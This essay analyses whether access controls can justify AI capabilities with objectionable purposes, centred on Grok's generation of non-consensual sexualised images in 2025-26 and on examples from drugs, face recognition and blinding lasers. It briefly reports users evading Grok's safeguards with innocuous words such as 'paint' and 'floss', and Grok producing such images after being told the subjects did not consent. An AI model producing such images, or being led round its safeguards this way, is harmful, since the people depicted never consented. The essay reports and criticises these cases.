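# Whether access controls can justify building a capability with an objectionable purpose

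## The question and the terms it needs

An access control is a rule or mechanism that sets who may use a tool, what they may use it for, or how closely they are monitored. Pharmacies, gun dealers and banks have worked under such controls for decades. Developers of artificial intelligence now check customers' identities, release some models only to approved organisations, or keep a model on their own servers and filter what people ask of it. When critics call a system dangerous, its developer can reply that dangerous people will not get hold of it. This reply clearly has force if the critics fear misuse, but it is much less clear what it achieves if they object to the tool's purpose and would object whoever held it.

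### The Grok paywall of January 2026

Both complaints came up in a dispute over Grok, a chatbot developed by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into X, his social media platform. According to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the findings of an investigation under Canadian privacy law, people can open a Grok chat within X, tag the @Grok account in a public thread and get a reply there, or use a separate Grok app and website. In March 2025 xAI enabled the @Grok account to generate images, and about a month later to edit them. On 23 and 24 December 2025 it added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other users' photographs.

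Within days people were using Grok to undress real women and children. X and xAI told the Commissioner that "adversarial users" had got round the safeguards with innocent-looking words such as "paint" and "floss", but many users asked openly. *Musk's Grok under fire over sexualised images despite new limits*, published by Free Malaysia Today, gave "put her in a bikini" and "remove her clothes" as typical requests. Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*, reported a 24-hour count of the @Grok account's images by Genevieve Oh, who researches deepfakes (realistic synthetic images of real people). Oh found that the account produced about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour, some 85% of its output. The five other leading sites for such material averaged 79 an hour. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit,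 put the total at about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, more than 23,000 of them of children. The Canadian Commissioner took no position on the volume, but noted that the companies did not deny that the images were there.

Late on Thursday 8 January, US time, the @Grok account announced that image generation and editing were now "limited to paying subscribers", and linked to a subscription page. The limit applied only to free users who tagged @Grok in a thread. Hart (2026), in *No, Grok hasn’t paywalled its deepfake image feature*, found that the edit button still worked for everyone, and that the Grok tab in X, the separate app and the website all still carried out requests from free accounts, including one to undress someone completely. Subscribers could still tag @Grok under a stranger's photograph for $8 a month, as 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* pointed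 out, and the result still appeared in feeds that anyone on X could see.

There was still a case for limiting Grok's image generation to paid users. *X limits Grok AI image generation feature to paid users* (Gilmour, 2026) notes that subscribers have given X their name and payment details. The company can therefore, in principle, identify someone who abuses the tool. Musk had already warned that people who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it, and that threat works only if offenders can be identified. A fee also reduces the number of users. LexisNexis (2026) carried a news report of a noticeable decline in explicit deepfakes on the first day, and Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a US non-profit, acknowledged that the paywall might limit the scale and curb some misuse.

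Henry Ajder, a British specialist in deepfakes, told Nolan that users can easily supply false details and temporary payment methods, and that the scheme identifies offenders only after the image exists. Ashley St Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children and a target of the images, said that many of the accounts targeting her were already verified. She added that the change left victims to report each case to the police.

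The British government and the European Commission rejected the paywall on different grounds. On Friday 9 January, the office of the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, said that X had merely turned a feature for creating unlawful images into "a premium service". heise online reported in *British government on handling Musk's AI Grok* that the office also said the move proved X could act fast when it wanted to. Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the Commission, said, "This doesn't change our fundamental issue, paid subscription or non-paid subscription." He said platforms should design their systems so that they cannot generate such images.

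On 14 January X moved closer to what Regnier had asked for. Its safety team announced technical measures to stop the @Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, and applied them to all users, including subscribers (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). X also began to block the generation of images of real people in bikinis or underwear in places where the law forbids it. It kept the subscription requirement on the @Grok account, which it now called an "extra layer of protection" (quoted in Channels TV, 2026, *Musk’s Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash*).

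The flood of images on the public account subsided, but Grok could still make them. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reports that nine reporters tested Grok after X announced the curbs, and that it still made sexualised images of people after being warned that the subjects did not consent. By 19 March xAI had also put image generation in the app and on the website behind a subscription. In June the Canadian Commissioner found that the companies had introduced layered safeguards but had not shown them to be effective. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation on 12 January. It welcomed the changes of 14 January (Ofcom, 2026) but did not close the case, which was still open in October. According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, Ofcom could not pursue the standalone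 service for producing illegal images because the Online Safety Act does not cover that form of generation. Ofcom therefore could not act against such generation in the app and on the website, which the January paywall had left open.

### Whether a capability is secure and whether it should exist

Much of the criticism of the paywall concerned security: free users could get around it, people could pass it with false names, and verified abusers already had access. Better engineering and stricter checks could in principle fix all of these faults, but Regnier's complaint would still stand. Suppose X had closed the app and the website, demanded a passport from each subscriber and logged every request against a named person. A subscriber could still have used the service to undress St Clair in an image. The police would have found him more quickly, and that prospect might have deterred him, which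 is a real benefit. But if he had gone ahead, the service would have done what its operator had agreed to sell him.

The difficulty is that an access control checks the user, while the person with most at stake in a sexualised image is usually someone else. This was the central issue in the Canadian investigation, where the Commissioner asked whether the companies had valid consent from the people in the pictures. X and xAI answered that they had no process for obtaining it and did not need one, since "users bear primary responsibility" for what they generate. The Commissioner replied that the companies had to answer for the consent themselves because they had developed the tool, hosted it and offered it to the public in the course of business. The location block of 14 January also depends on where the user is, so it does not protect a woman in Britain if the man editing her photograph lives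 in a country without such a law.

Some controls might still meet the complaint. A swimwear company might use an image editor on pictures of models who have signed a release, and a service that required proof of the release would be checking the consent that matters. The Commissioner's remedy leaves room for such a control. The office found that a reasonable person would consider the production of these deepfakes inappropriate, but, as JURIST reported in *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users' valid consent* (2026), it recommended that X suspend Grok until comprehensive privacy safeguards were in place, rather than close it permanently. The objection was to undressing people who have not agreed to it, which is a small part of what an image editor can do.

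The two questions are also separate in ordinary life. A hospital that keeps its painkillers in an unlocked cupboard has a security problem, and it should buy a lock and go on treating pain. Checking customers' identification would not help a pharmacist who stocks a powder marketed for spiking drinks, because the product's purpose is objectionable.

### Terms

A *capability* is something a system enables a person to do, such as finding flaws in software or picking out one face in a crowd. One product may offer many capabilities. In the Grok case, the disputed capability was turning an ordinary photograph of a real person into a sexualised one, but the same model could also draw landscapes.

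*Access control* covers any rule or mechanism that limits who may use a capability, for what, or under what monitoring. Pharmacies in the United States keep the decongestant pseudoephedrine behind the counter because criminals can make methamphetamine from it. They ask buyers for identification, limit how much each may buy and record the sale. Hart described X's approach as "limiting access rather than constraining use", in contrast to the strict guardrails that Google and OpenAI tend to place on their tools. The term is broader here than in Hart's usage because it includes rules that let a licensed person use a capability for some purposes but not others. It does not include a block on everyone, which, if it works, leaves nobody with the capability through that product and no one to vet. The underlying model may still be able to produce the image, so the block depends on the filter that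 enforces it.

In a *know-your-customer (KYC) check*, the supplier verifies a customer's identity, and sometimes their affiliation and stated purpose, before serving them. A licensed gun dealer in the United States does this by inspecting a buyer's photo identification and running a background check. Taking a card payment falls well short of a KYC check. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because anyone could buy the platform's "verified" badge without a meaningful identity check, according to *EUがXにDSA史上初の制裁金1億2000万ユーロを科した*, a record of the case on the Japanese website 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう. The EU accepted X's corrective measures in July 2026, as Boursorama reported in *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026), but in January a paid badge was still poor evidence of who had bought it.

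*Gated release* means making a model available only to selected or approved users. Some gated releases give users a copy of the model, and the developer then has to trust them to safeguard it. Under an *API restriction*, the developer keeps the model and lets customers use it only through its application programming interface (API), a channel through which one program sends requests to another. The developer can filter and log these requests and cut off a customer's access.

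A *dual-use* capability serves both permissible and harmful ends, as pseudoephedrine and kitchen knives do. Almost anything is dual-use if one contrived use is enough to qualify it, so the label is not very informative without knowing how common each use is and how much good or harm it does.

*Justification* and *legitimacy* are easy to confuse because people often dispute both at once. A justification for building something is a set of sufficient reasons to think that building it is right. Legitimacy is an actor's right to make that decision, whether or not the decision is good. A neighbour who hands out leftover antibiotics may choose the correct drug but has no authority to prescribe it, while a doctor has that authority and may still prescribe the wrong drug. A company could likewise have good reasons for building a tool without having the right to decide for everyone else who gets it.

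The EU's ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December 2026 (Vergnolle, 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*), and Britain has planned its own ban. Such a law may include a *safeguard defence*, which excuses the maker of a banned tool who took adequate steps to prevent wrongful use. A shopkeeper charged with selling alcohol to a child relies on a similar rule when he shows that his staff asked for proof of age.

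The remaining term is *objectionable purpose*, and in most real cases people dispute whether it applies. Few would defend an app that does nothing except undress strangers. Grok is a harder case. The companies told the Canadian Commissioner that people used it for "personal" and "artistic" purposes, and an image editor has thousands of harmless uses. The 85% of output that Oh counted on the public account and the "Spicy Mode" that xAI offered its users are evidence on the other side. Which evidence shows what the tool is for depends on whether its purpose comes from the maker's intention, the design or what people mostly do with it, and philosophers and courts have theories supporting each view. Face recognition, research on dangerous pathogens and software that finds security flaws are more contested still, because their makers can name a protective use that many people value. A claim that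 such a capability has an objectionable purpose needs testing against evidence about how it works and who uses it for what.

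## The argument for building under access control, premise by premise

A developer that is accused of building something dangerous and responds by pointing to its access controls is relying on an argument with five premises, though companies rarely write them all down.

1. *Value.* The capability has a permissible and valuable use.
2. *Hands.* The serious objection to it is that the wrong people would use it.
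3. *Containment.* Access controls will keep it, well enough, with people who use it permissibly.
4. *Necessity.* Nothing less dangerous would do the same good.
5. *Authority.* Whoever chooses the users has the right to choose them.

If all five premises hold, the developer may build the capability under access control. The argument does not establish a duty to build it.

The argument works for pseudoephedrine sold from behind the pharmacy counter. The drug is useful, the serious complaint concerns a minority of its buyers, and the controls keep most of the supply away from them. If another decongestant worked just as well and was useless for making methamphetamine, the necessity premise would fail, and pharmacists would have good reason to stock that one instead.

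### What the premises commit a developer to

The value premise is the easiest to satisfy, because a developer can nearly always name a respectable use. The benefit of that use has to outweigh whatever harm gets past the controls. It does not have to be the most common use, as long as the controls can separate good users from bad ones.

The hands premise concerns *the* serious objection, so a developer who relies on it is denying that any other objection has comparable weight. Published proposals for access control tend to start from cases where that denial is plausible. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher and a bioterrorist could ask it in the same words, and Wybitul argues that the harm depends on who is asking and why. Wybitul limits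 the proposal to such grey-zone requests and accepts that others are clearly harmful. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) likewise presents access control as a way out of an "all-or-nothing choice" between deploying a dual-use capability and withholding it. That choice is a problem only if giving the capability to some people would be good.

Containment requires that the controls admit the right people and that those people then use the tool permissibly. For this reason *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would reserve the most capable systems for vetted organisations and vetted purposes, and log what they do. The phrase "well enough" allows for some failures, and how many depends on how much good the tool does and how much harm each failure causes.

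Developers could reasonably ask for a weaker necessity premise, like the one radiation regulators apply when deciding which uses of a hazardous thing are worth having. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Justification of Practices, Including Non-Medical Human Imaging* (2014) advises governments to consider alternatives that don't use radiation, but not to reject a practice merely because an alternative exists, since the alternative will have its own drawbacks and may not achieve quite the same benefit. Under this standard, a practice needs only a positive net benefit, and the regulator does not have to search for the best option. That seems fair when the alternative is speculative, but when a safer tool demonstrably does the same job, there seems to be little reason to build the more dangerous one.

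British radiation law is stricter about who may decide than anything AI developers currently face. The UK government's *The Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation Regulations 2004* (2019) describes rules under which the government decides whether a new type of practice is justified, and the minister who decides must be functionally separate from anyone who promotes or uses it. If a minister has such a connection, a different minister decides. A company that builds a capability, sells it and picks the customers would fail this test. Its choices might still be good, because whether a choice is justified is a separate question from whether the company had legitimate authority to make it.

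### Five objections and the premises they dispute

The *wrong-hands objection* is that a tool is acceptable for some people to use, but others would misuse it. Critics who raise it accept that the tool has a good use but doubt that the developer can keep malicious users out. Once access checks turn away nearly every malicious applicant, these critics have little left to object to.

The *leak objection* is that the tool will escape the controls through theft, copying, insiders or error. It also concerns containment, but the people involved never apply for access, so stricter screening of applicants does not stop them. Better security weakens the objection by making a leak less likely, but it does not rule one out, and nobody can recall a model file once copies are circulating.

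Critics who raise the *intended-use objection* hold that the tool's intended use is wrong, whoever the user is. They reject the value premise because a wrongful use is not permissible, and the hands premise because replacing the users would not help. Tighter identity checks don't answer these critics, because the checks only identify users more accurately and don't change the use they object to.

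The *existence objection* is that a tool's mere existence wrongs or endangers people, even if hardly anyone uses it. The dispute is again over the hands premise, because the alleged wrong comes before there are any users. Clearview AI, an American company that built a face-recognition service on a huge collection of photographs, met this objection in the Netherlands. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*, the Dutch privacy regulator decided in May 2024 to fine the company €30.5 million for unlawfully processing personal data, including biometric data. Clearview says it serves only intelligence and law-enforcement agencies. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the regulator held that this did not exempt Clearview, because a private company had created and maintained the database. The trade publication Biometric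 Update quoted the regulator as saying that Clearview "should never have built the database", a complaint that stricter vetting of police forces would not have addressed.

Some objections to a capability's existence are really objections to the risk that it will leak. If people fear a stored virus only because it might escape, a more secure laboratory does reduce the risk they fear. An objection is distinctly about existence only if it would still apply when a leak was impossible.

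Finally, the *authority objection* is that the authority premise is false because those who build the tool and choose its users have no right to make that choice for everyone else. Better controls can even strengthen this objection, because they give those people more power over who benefits.

None of the five is aimed at the necessity premise. A critic can dispute that premise only by showing that a specific alternative works.

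Radiation regulators already treat purpose and control as separate questions. According to the IAEA leaflet *Justification and optimization*, a regulator first asks whether a use of radiation brings a net overall benefit, and only then how to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. Under the agency's guide, even a source weak enough to be exempt from licensing needs a justified use. Some uses are ruled out in advance, including radioactive toys and jewellery and scanning people to catch thieves. Scanning people for smuggled goods is normally unjustified, though a government or regulator may consider it in exceptional circumstances. Only a government may approve scans for concealed objects that threaten national security. All three kinds of scan could use the same machine, dose and operator training.

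This is good evidence that regulators can judge a purpose separately from the competence of the people pursuing it. It is weaker evidence that any purpose is wrong in itself, because the general test in radiation protection weighs benefit against harm. According to the leaflet, the decision on justification also depends partly on how far protection can be improved. Controls can therefore help justify a use when the objection is that its risk is too large.

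### A tool that does harm in the wrong hands

A hypothetical example shows how much access controls can achieve. Tool A finds flaws in software, and 10,000 people would use it if it were openly released. Of these, 100 are malicious, and each does 100 units of harm. Another 100 are key defenders, who maintain widely used software, and each produces 10 units of benefit by repairing flaws. The remaining 9,800 get 0.5 units of benefit each. Open release would produce 1,000 units of benefit from the defenders and 4,900 from the ordinary users. It would also cause 10,000 units of harm, for a net loss of 4,100.

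Now suppose the developer tries to admit only the 100 defenders. All 100 malicious users apply, and each has a one in 500 chance of getting through, so on average 0.2 of them get in and do 20 units of harm. There is also a 5% chance that the tool leaks and does the same 10,000 units of harm as open release, which adds 500 units of expected harm. The defenders gain 1,000 units of benefit, so the expected net benefit is 480 units.

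| Case | Benefit | Harm by admitted users | Expected harm from a leak | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A, open to 10,000 | 5,900 | 10,000 | 0 | −4,100 |
| Tool A, gated to 100 defenders | 1,000 | 20 | 500 | +480 |
| Tool B, open to 10,000 | 100,000 | 150,000 | 0 | −50,000 |
| Tool B, 100 vetted customers | 1,000 | 1,500 | 0 | −500 |
| Tool B, no customers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gated release deprives the 9,800 ordinary users of 4,900 units of benefit, but it still turns a harmful release into a useful one, consistent with the argument for access control. The result depends mainly on the risk of a leak. Perfect vetting would add only 20 units to the net figure, whereas halving the leak risk would add 250. Gated release breaks even when the expected harm from a leak reaches 980 units, which happens at a leak risk of 9.8%. Above that, the developer should not build tool A, even for a hundred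 honest defenders.

The necessity premise can fail here even though tool A's total is positive. Suppose a simpler program, useless to attackers, gave each defender 6 units of benefit. It would yield 600, more than tool A's 480. At 4 units each, it would yield only 400, and tool A would be worth its risk. Tool A would meet the IAEA's weaker standard in both cases.

It is hard to know whether a real gate could keep the risk below 9.8%. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models the ways a sophisticated adversary can get round a restriction, including theft, leaks, resold access, training a copy on the model's outputs, and a rival's release. Commey combines these into a constant yearly rate, λ, so the chance that the adversary has an adequate substitute by year *t* is 1 − e^(−λt). A 9.8% chance over one year corresponds to a λ of about 0.10, or an average wait of nearly ten years.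 For sophisticated adversaries, Commey assumes, for illustration, a baseline λ of 0.95, or an average wait of about one year. At that rate, the chance passes 9.8% after about forty days.

That comparison is too harsh on tool A in two ways. Commey's rate includes substitutes that adversaries develop for themselves, and tool A's maker is not to blame for those. And a foreign intelligence agency that steals a copy may well keep it to itself, so most of the 100 malicious users would still not have the tool. A leak to one capable thief could do much less harm than open release, or much more if the thief is the most dangerous of them.

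Commey then compares four policies: controlled access, early access for defenders followed by public release, immediate release of a downloadable model with safeguards, and release with minimal restrictions. Controlled access gave the best result in 18.3% of 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Its share rose from 2.5% where casual misuse was lowest to 38.2% where it was highest, and fell from 25.3% to 12.9% as determined adversaries became quicker to find substitutes. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend a good deal on the ranges Commey chose, but the trends make sense. Tool A's users do a great deal of harm under open access and its leak risk is modest, so it is among the cases where controlled access does well.

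Access controls can also be temporary. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a contest between attackers and defenders of software, in which the laboratory moves first by deciding who gets a new model and when. Defenders have to build and test a repair, while attackers need only turn a flaw into a weapon, so giving both sides the same model speeds up the attackers more. Giving defenders a head start was the laboratory's best choice in 80–95% of the simulated cases. Commey cautions that even a long head start can be too short for defenders to finish. If defenders take two years on average to deploy their protection and adversaries find a substitute in three months, a one-year window succeeds only about 11% of the time.

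Both models begin with a laboratory deciding how to release a dual-use model. Commey's laboratory already has the model and gives it to somebody under each of the four policies. The results can help a developer choose access controls for tool A, but not decide whether to build a tool whose ordinary use is the harm.

### A tool that does harm in every customer's hands

Tool B might be a service that digitally undresses strangers in photographs. Each customer gains 10 units by doing 15 units of harm to other people. Even if its developer has every advantage that tool A lacked (100 customers, perfect vetting and no chance of a leak), the customers gain 1,000 units and the people they harm lose 1,500, a net loss of 500.

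Each additional customer lowers the total by another 5 units, so the best number of customers is zero. Gating worked for tool A because it excluded the 100 people who did the harm. Tool B's customers all do the same harm, so gating can change only how many there are.

Vetting may still deter some of tool B's customers, as it might have deterred Grok's subscribers. Deterrence helps here because customers stop using the tool, which moves the total towards zero.

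### Where this reasoning is open to dispute

**Restricting access to a harmful tool does reduce the harm.** If 10,000 people would otherwise use tool B, cutting them to 100 lowers the harm from 150,000 units to 1,500. That would spare many people, and a regulator who could get nothing stricter should accept it. But this reduction is relative to open sale, and compared with never building the tool, the restricted version adds 1,500 units of harm. The developer can claim the reduction only with evidence that the realistic alternative is an uncontrolled tool B, perhaps from a competitor.

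Some philosophers would reject the rationing defence even if the evidence supported it. Deontologists judge choices by whether they comply with moral duties, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) explains that on the most familiar versions, a person may not commit certain wrongs even to minimise the number of wrongs of the same kind. On a rival view, the "utilitarianism of rights", respect for rights should be maximised, so a gated tool B could be defensible if it replaced something worse.

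**The calculation counts the wrongdoer's gain.** It credits Tool B's customers with 1,000 units because they enjoyed or profited from harming someone. Economists disagree over whether such gains should count. Miceli (2021), in *Should Offenders' Gains Be Counted?*, traces the dispute to Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime, which measured the net harm of an offence as the victim's loss minus the offender's benefit. George Stigler objected in 1970 that there was no evidence that society values the satisfaction a murderer or arsonist gets. Lewin and Trumbull argued in 1990 that calling conduct criminal already implies that it has no social value. Steven Shavell took the middle position that society tends to give little credit to pleasure in the victim's suffering, but more to an ordinary benefit such as arriving on time.

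For tool B as described, leaving out the gain lowers the result for 100 customers to minus 1,500, and the best number of customers is still zero. The omission matters more if the gain is larger. Suppose each customer gained 20 units from the same 15 units of harm. Counting the gain, 100 customers would yield plus 500 and 10,000 would yield plus 50,000, so the developer should sell to everyone. Without the gain, the best number is still zero. Arithmetic alone therefore supports the case against tool B only while the harm exceeds the gain. If the gain is larger than the harm, the critic needs a reason not to count it.

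David Friedman argued in 2000 that if economists first sort people into the deserving and the undeserving, and then ignore the benefits to the undeserving, they have assumed their conclusion. Miceli also favours counting offenders' gains, partly because laws can be unjust and the person the law labels an offender may be in the right. Both points apply to tool B. A critic who excludes the customers' gain because the use is wrong has already assumed the intended-use objection, and must defend it on other grounds, such as the rights of the people harmed.

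A strict rights view provides those grounds because it rules out weighing some people's benefits against harm to others. The philosopher Robert Nozick held that rights limit what anyone may do to a person, however much others would benefit. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains, he thought a benefit can make up for a loss to the same person, but not for a loss to someone else. On this view, no gain to tool B's customers, however large, could make up for the harm to the people they target. Those people could waive their rights, as boxers do when they agree to a match, so proof of their consent would change the case.

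Strict views of this kind raise a problem for tool A too, because the victims of a leak also suffer for other people's benefit. One common answer is the doctrine of double effect, which forbids intending certain evils but sometimes allows risking them for a good enough end. Tool A's developer foresees a leak and tries to prevent it, whereas tool B's developer sells the harmful use and needs customers to go through with it, which looks much more like intending the harm.

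A more lenient deontological tradition forbids *causing* certain evils, but does not count merely enabling someone else to commit them as causing them. Tool B's developer could argue that it only enabled its customers, much as X and xAI argued that users bear primary responsibility for what they make with Grok. This argument is weak if the developer designed the tool for that use, but it shows that someone who believes in strict rights must still determine who has violated them.

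**Most tools have mixed purposes**, unlike Tools A and B, which are both pure cases. Suppose 100 vetted customers each gain 10 units from a tool, some by causing 15 units of harm each and the rest without harming anyone. The total stays positive until two-thirds of the customers are doing harm. If 60 of them are, the total is still plus 100 units, and a developer could call that a net benefit even though most customers were using the tool to wrong someone.

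The necessity premise closes much of this gap. If the developer can block the harmful use and keep the harmless one, the 40 harmless customers still gain their 400 units and nobody suffers, so the developer cannot cite those customers as a reason to supply the harmful use. This is the objection to an image editor that both retouches holiday photographs and makes fake nude images of strangers. If no filter or licence condition can separate the uses, the developer has to justify the tool as a whole, and the dispute is then about how much of its use is wrongful and whether the developer designed it for wrongful use.

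## How to tell what a capability is for

The purposes of Tools A and B were stipulated. With a real system, the developer and its critics usually describe the purpose differently, and the value premise (that the capability has a permissible and valuable use) depends on whose description is right. Some philosophers think the critics are wrong to assume that a tool can have a good or bad purpose of its own.

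### Whether a tool can have values

The *value-neutrality thesis* is the view that only people's uses of technology are good or bad, not the technology itself. A popular version is the slogan "guns don't kill people, people kill people." If the thesis is true, every objection to a tool seems to be an objection to its users, and access controls are at least the right kind of answer.

The American philosopher Joseph Pitt published a full defence of the thesis in 2014. Miller's *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* reconstructs his argument as follows. If artefacts contain values in any interesting sense, people must be able to identify those values by observing the artefacts, but nobody can. Artefacts therefore contain no values, or contain them only in the trivial sense that people made choices when building them and all human choices reflect values.

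Pitt was arguing partly against the political theorist Langdon Winner. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), Winner wrote that the New York planner Robert Moses had ordered unusually low overpasses above the Long Island parkways to stop buses from passing underneath, which kept out Black New Yorkers who relied on public transport to reach the beaches. Pitt replied that a drawing of such an overpass contains numbers for its height and the depth of its roadbed, and nothing in the drawing marks either number as racist.

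Other scholars have since disputed Winner's account of Moses's motives. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, argues that this doesn't save Pitt's claim that artefacts *cannot* embody values, because one possible bridge of the kind Winner described would refute it. Heyndels also thinks Pitt looks for values in the wrong place. A list of a bridge's physical properties omits its function, and without functions nobody could say that a car was faulty. Biologists identify the functions of organs, and historians work out what a planner wanted from letters and orders. The dispute over Moses is about that sort of evidence, so it is at least one that evidence could settle.

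Even if Pitt is right that makers' ends don't pass into the things they build, this does little to help access controls justify a capability built for a bad end. Pitt accepts that people build things with ends in mind, so a critic can still object to the maker's decision to build it. Vetting the customers doesn't answer that objection either. How an outsider can find out the purpose matters more than whether it belongs to the tool or its maker.

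Pitt's opponents disagree about how to do that. Kroes and van de Poel (2014) argue in *Can technology embody values?* that a thing embodies a value if its designed features can contribute to that value and its designers gave it those features for that reason. A sea dike embodies safety because it holds back floods and engineers build it to do so. A bread knife may contribute to someone's health, but its makers design it to cut, so it doesn't embody health.

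The philosopher Michael Klenk raises two difficulties for this account. Designers' intentions are hard to recover from an object, since a designer may have chosen a wooden handle because wood was cheap, felt good or was available locally. Those intentions are also fixed when the object is designed, although people may later use it for something quite different. Heyndels answers the second difficulty by counting later intended uses as well as original ones. By most accounts, Alfred Nobel did not intend dynamite for killing people, but its use for killing helps explain why people kept making it.

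Klenk's own proposal starts from *affordances*, the actions that a thing makes possible for particular people in particular circumstances. An assault rifle makes killing easy, so it has a negative value whatever its designer intended. But a determined murderer could also kill with a spoon, so Klenk asks how many people would gain the ability, how likely they would be to succeed, and how normal the circumstances are, while accepting that no formula defines "normal". These questions are useful for judging how dangerous a capability is, but less helpful for identifying its purpose, because a program that finds software flaws makes it easier both to repair a system and to break into it.

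Miller instead holds that an artefact embodies a value if it performs a value-laden function, needs certain features to do so effectively, and has those features for "no other reasonable justification". Miller's examples include the high bars that divide city benches into single seats and stop homeless people from sleeping on them. But a city could answer that the bars help frail people stand up. The last condition would then fail, although the bars would prevent sleeping just as well. Miller's principle works well for artefacts whose features have only one plausible explanation, but a maker who can offer a second can escape it.

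Miller also thinks that a bad purpose counts for more than an expected misuse. Engineers who expect misuse have to weigh it against the good uses, but nobody decides whether slavery is wrong by weighing it against cheaper goods. People who judge actions only by their results will reject this distinction, but it will be familiar to people who accept strict rights, because it is why the gains of tool B's customers could not make up for the harm to their targets.

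### Four tests of purpose

The debate suggests four tests for identifying a capability's purpose. The *intention test* is based on what the designers wanted the capability to do, and the *optimisation test* on what performance they selected and improved. For an AI model, this means the results its training rewarded. The *sales test* is based on what the seller tells customers the capability will do for them, and the *use test* on what those customers will foreseeably do with it.

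What a developer intends a model to do can differ from what the model is optimised to do. A developer may sincerely want to help doctors but train a model only to keep them talking. Heyndels describes a function that explains why a thing exists, as pumping blood explains why animals have hearts. Hearts also make a sound that doctors find useful, but that isn't what hearts are for. The optimisation test similarly distinguishes what training selected from its by-products.

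Four examples show how the tests work. The first two are a kitchen knife and a thumbscrew, an old torture instrument that crushes the fingers. The third is a general AI model that became good at hacking because it became good at writing code. The fourth is the same model after *fine-tuning* (further training on chosen examples) that taught it to refuse fewer hacking requests.

| | Intention | Optimisation | Sales | Foreseeable use |
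|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen knife | Preparing food | A sharp edge and a safe grip | Kitchenware | Nearly all cooking, some stabbings |
| Thumbscrew | Causing pain | Pressure on the fingers | A means of forcing confessions | Torture |
| General model | Help with many tasks | Working code and good answers | A general assistant | Mostly ordinary work, some attacks |
| Fine-tuned model | Fewer refusals for defenders | Compliance with hacking requests | A tool for security work | Depends on who gets it |

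The knife and the thumbscrew are easy cases because the tests lead to the same conclusion about each one. Manufacturers know that people stab each other with kitchen knives, but that use doesn't explain why the knives are shaped as they are or why shops sell them. The thumbscrew becomes a harder case if a museum commissions an exact replica. The replica would have the same effect on a finger, but the museum wants it only for display. Examining the object alone could not show whether it was made for display or for interrogation.

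For the general model, only the use test gives any support to an objection, and that objection is about misuse. A reviewer can check the developer's claim that hacking skill is a by-product against the training record. If the developer rewarded the model for breaking into practice systems, or chose between versions by their scores on hacking exercises, the developer was optimising for that skill too. Even if the skill is a by-product, once the developer has measured it, the developer can foresee attacks and has to take precautions against them.

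The tests give the most conflicting results for the fine-tuned model. A critic can point out that the developer deliberately trained it to help with hacking, and the developer can answer that it did so because the original model kept refusing legitimate security staff. Both may be right. Professional testers break into systems with the owners' permission to find weaknesses, and a request from one of them may look just like a request from a criminal. The training made the model more likely to help with intrusions, but whether an intrusion is permitted depends on an agreement between people outside the model.

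Access controls can change the result of the use test. If the developer gives the fine-tuned model only to testers with permission, the foreseeable use is mostly defence, but if it sells the model to anyone, the foreseeable use includes much more crime. The controls may be some evidence of what the developer intends, but they cannot change what the developer selected in training. So if the selected function is itself wrongful, no amount of vetting can answer an objection based on optimisation.

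The sales and use tests can also conflict, as when a maker advertises a phone-tracking app to worried parents but nearly all its customers secretly install it on their partners' phones. A maker who learns of this and changes nothing is in a different position from one who has just launched the app, because the business now depends on those customers.

### Blinding lasers and a ban by design purpose

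Governments faced these choices when they negotiated a treaty on lasers that blind soldiers. Doswald-Beck (1996), a lawyer for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which campaigned for a ban, describes the talks from the inside in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*. Armies already used lasers to measure distances and mark targets, and these could injure eyes by accident. The negotiators wanted to ban blinding weapons without banning these other lasers.

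Their drafts used different tests. In August 1994 Sweden proposed forbidding the use of laser beams against people with the "intention or expected result" of seriously damaging their eyesight, which combined the intention and use tests. The ICRC avoided both tests and proposed a ban on blinding as a method of warfare. Britain worried that a broad rule would expose soldiers to war-crimes charges when a range-finder hit someone's eye. The United States at first opposed any protocol. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* quotes the US delegate Michael Matheson, who said in January 1995 that the difficulties for legitimate lasers outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits". After a report by Human Rights Watch and pressure from members of Congress, the Pentagon changed its policy in September 1995.

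The protocol on blinding lasers that states adopted in Vienna on 13 October 1995 classifies weapons by what they were designed to do. It prohibits the use of laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, and it forbids states to transfer them to anyone. It does not cover blindness that is an incidental or collateral effect of a legitimate military use of lasers. States must still take all feasible precautions against permanent blindness when they use any laser, including training their forces. A banned laser and a permitted one could therefore cause the same injury.

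The negotiators of the ban on blinding laser weapons argued at length over the word "specifically". The French delegation took it to mean "exclusively", which would have let a maker escape the ban by adding a second function. The British preferred "primarily". The Americans said it included lasers for which blinding was one of several functions, and the ICRC urged delegates to write that meaning into the text. They did, so the ban covers weapons designed to blind as their sole combat function or as "one of their combat functions", even if they also have a respectable use.

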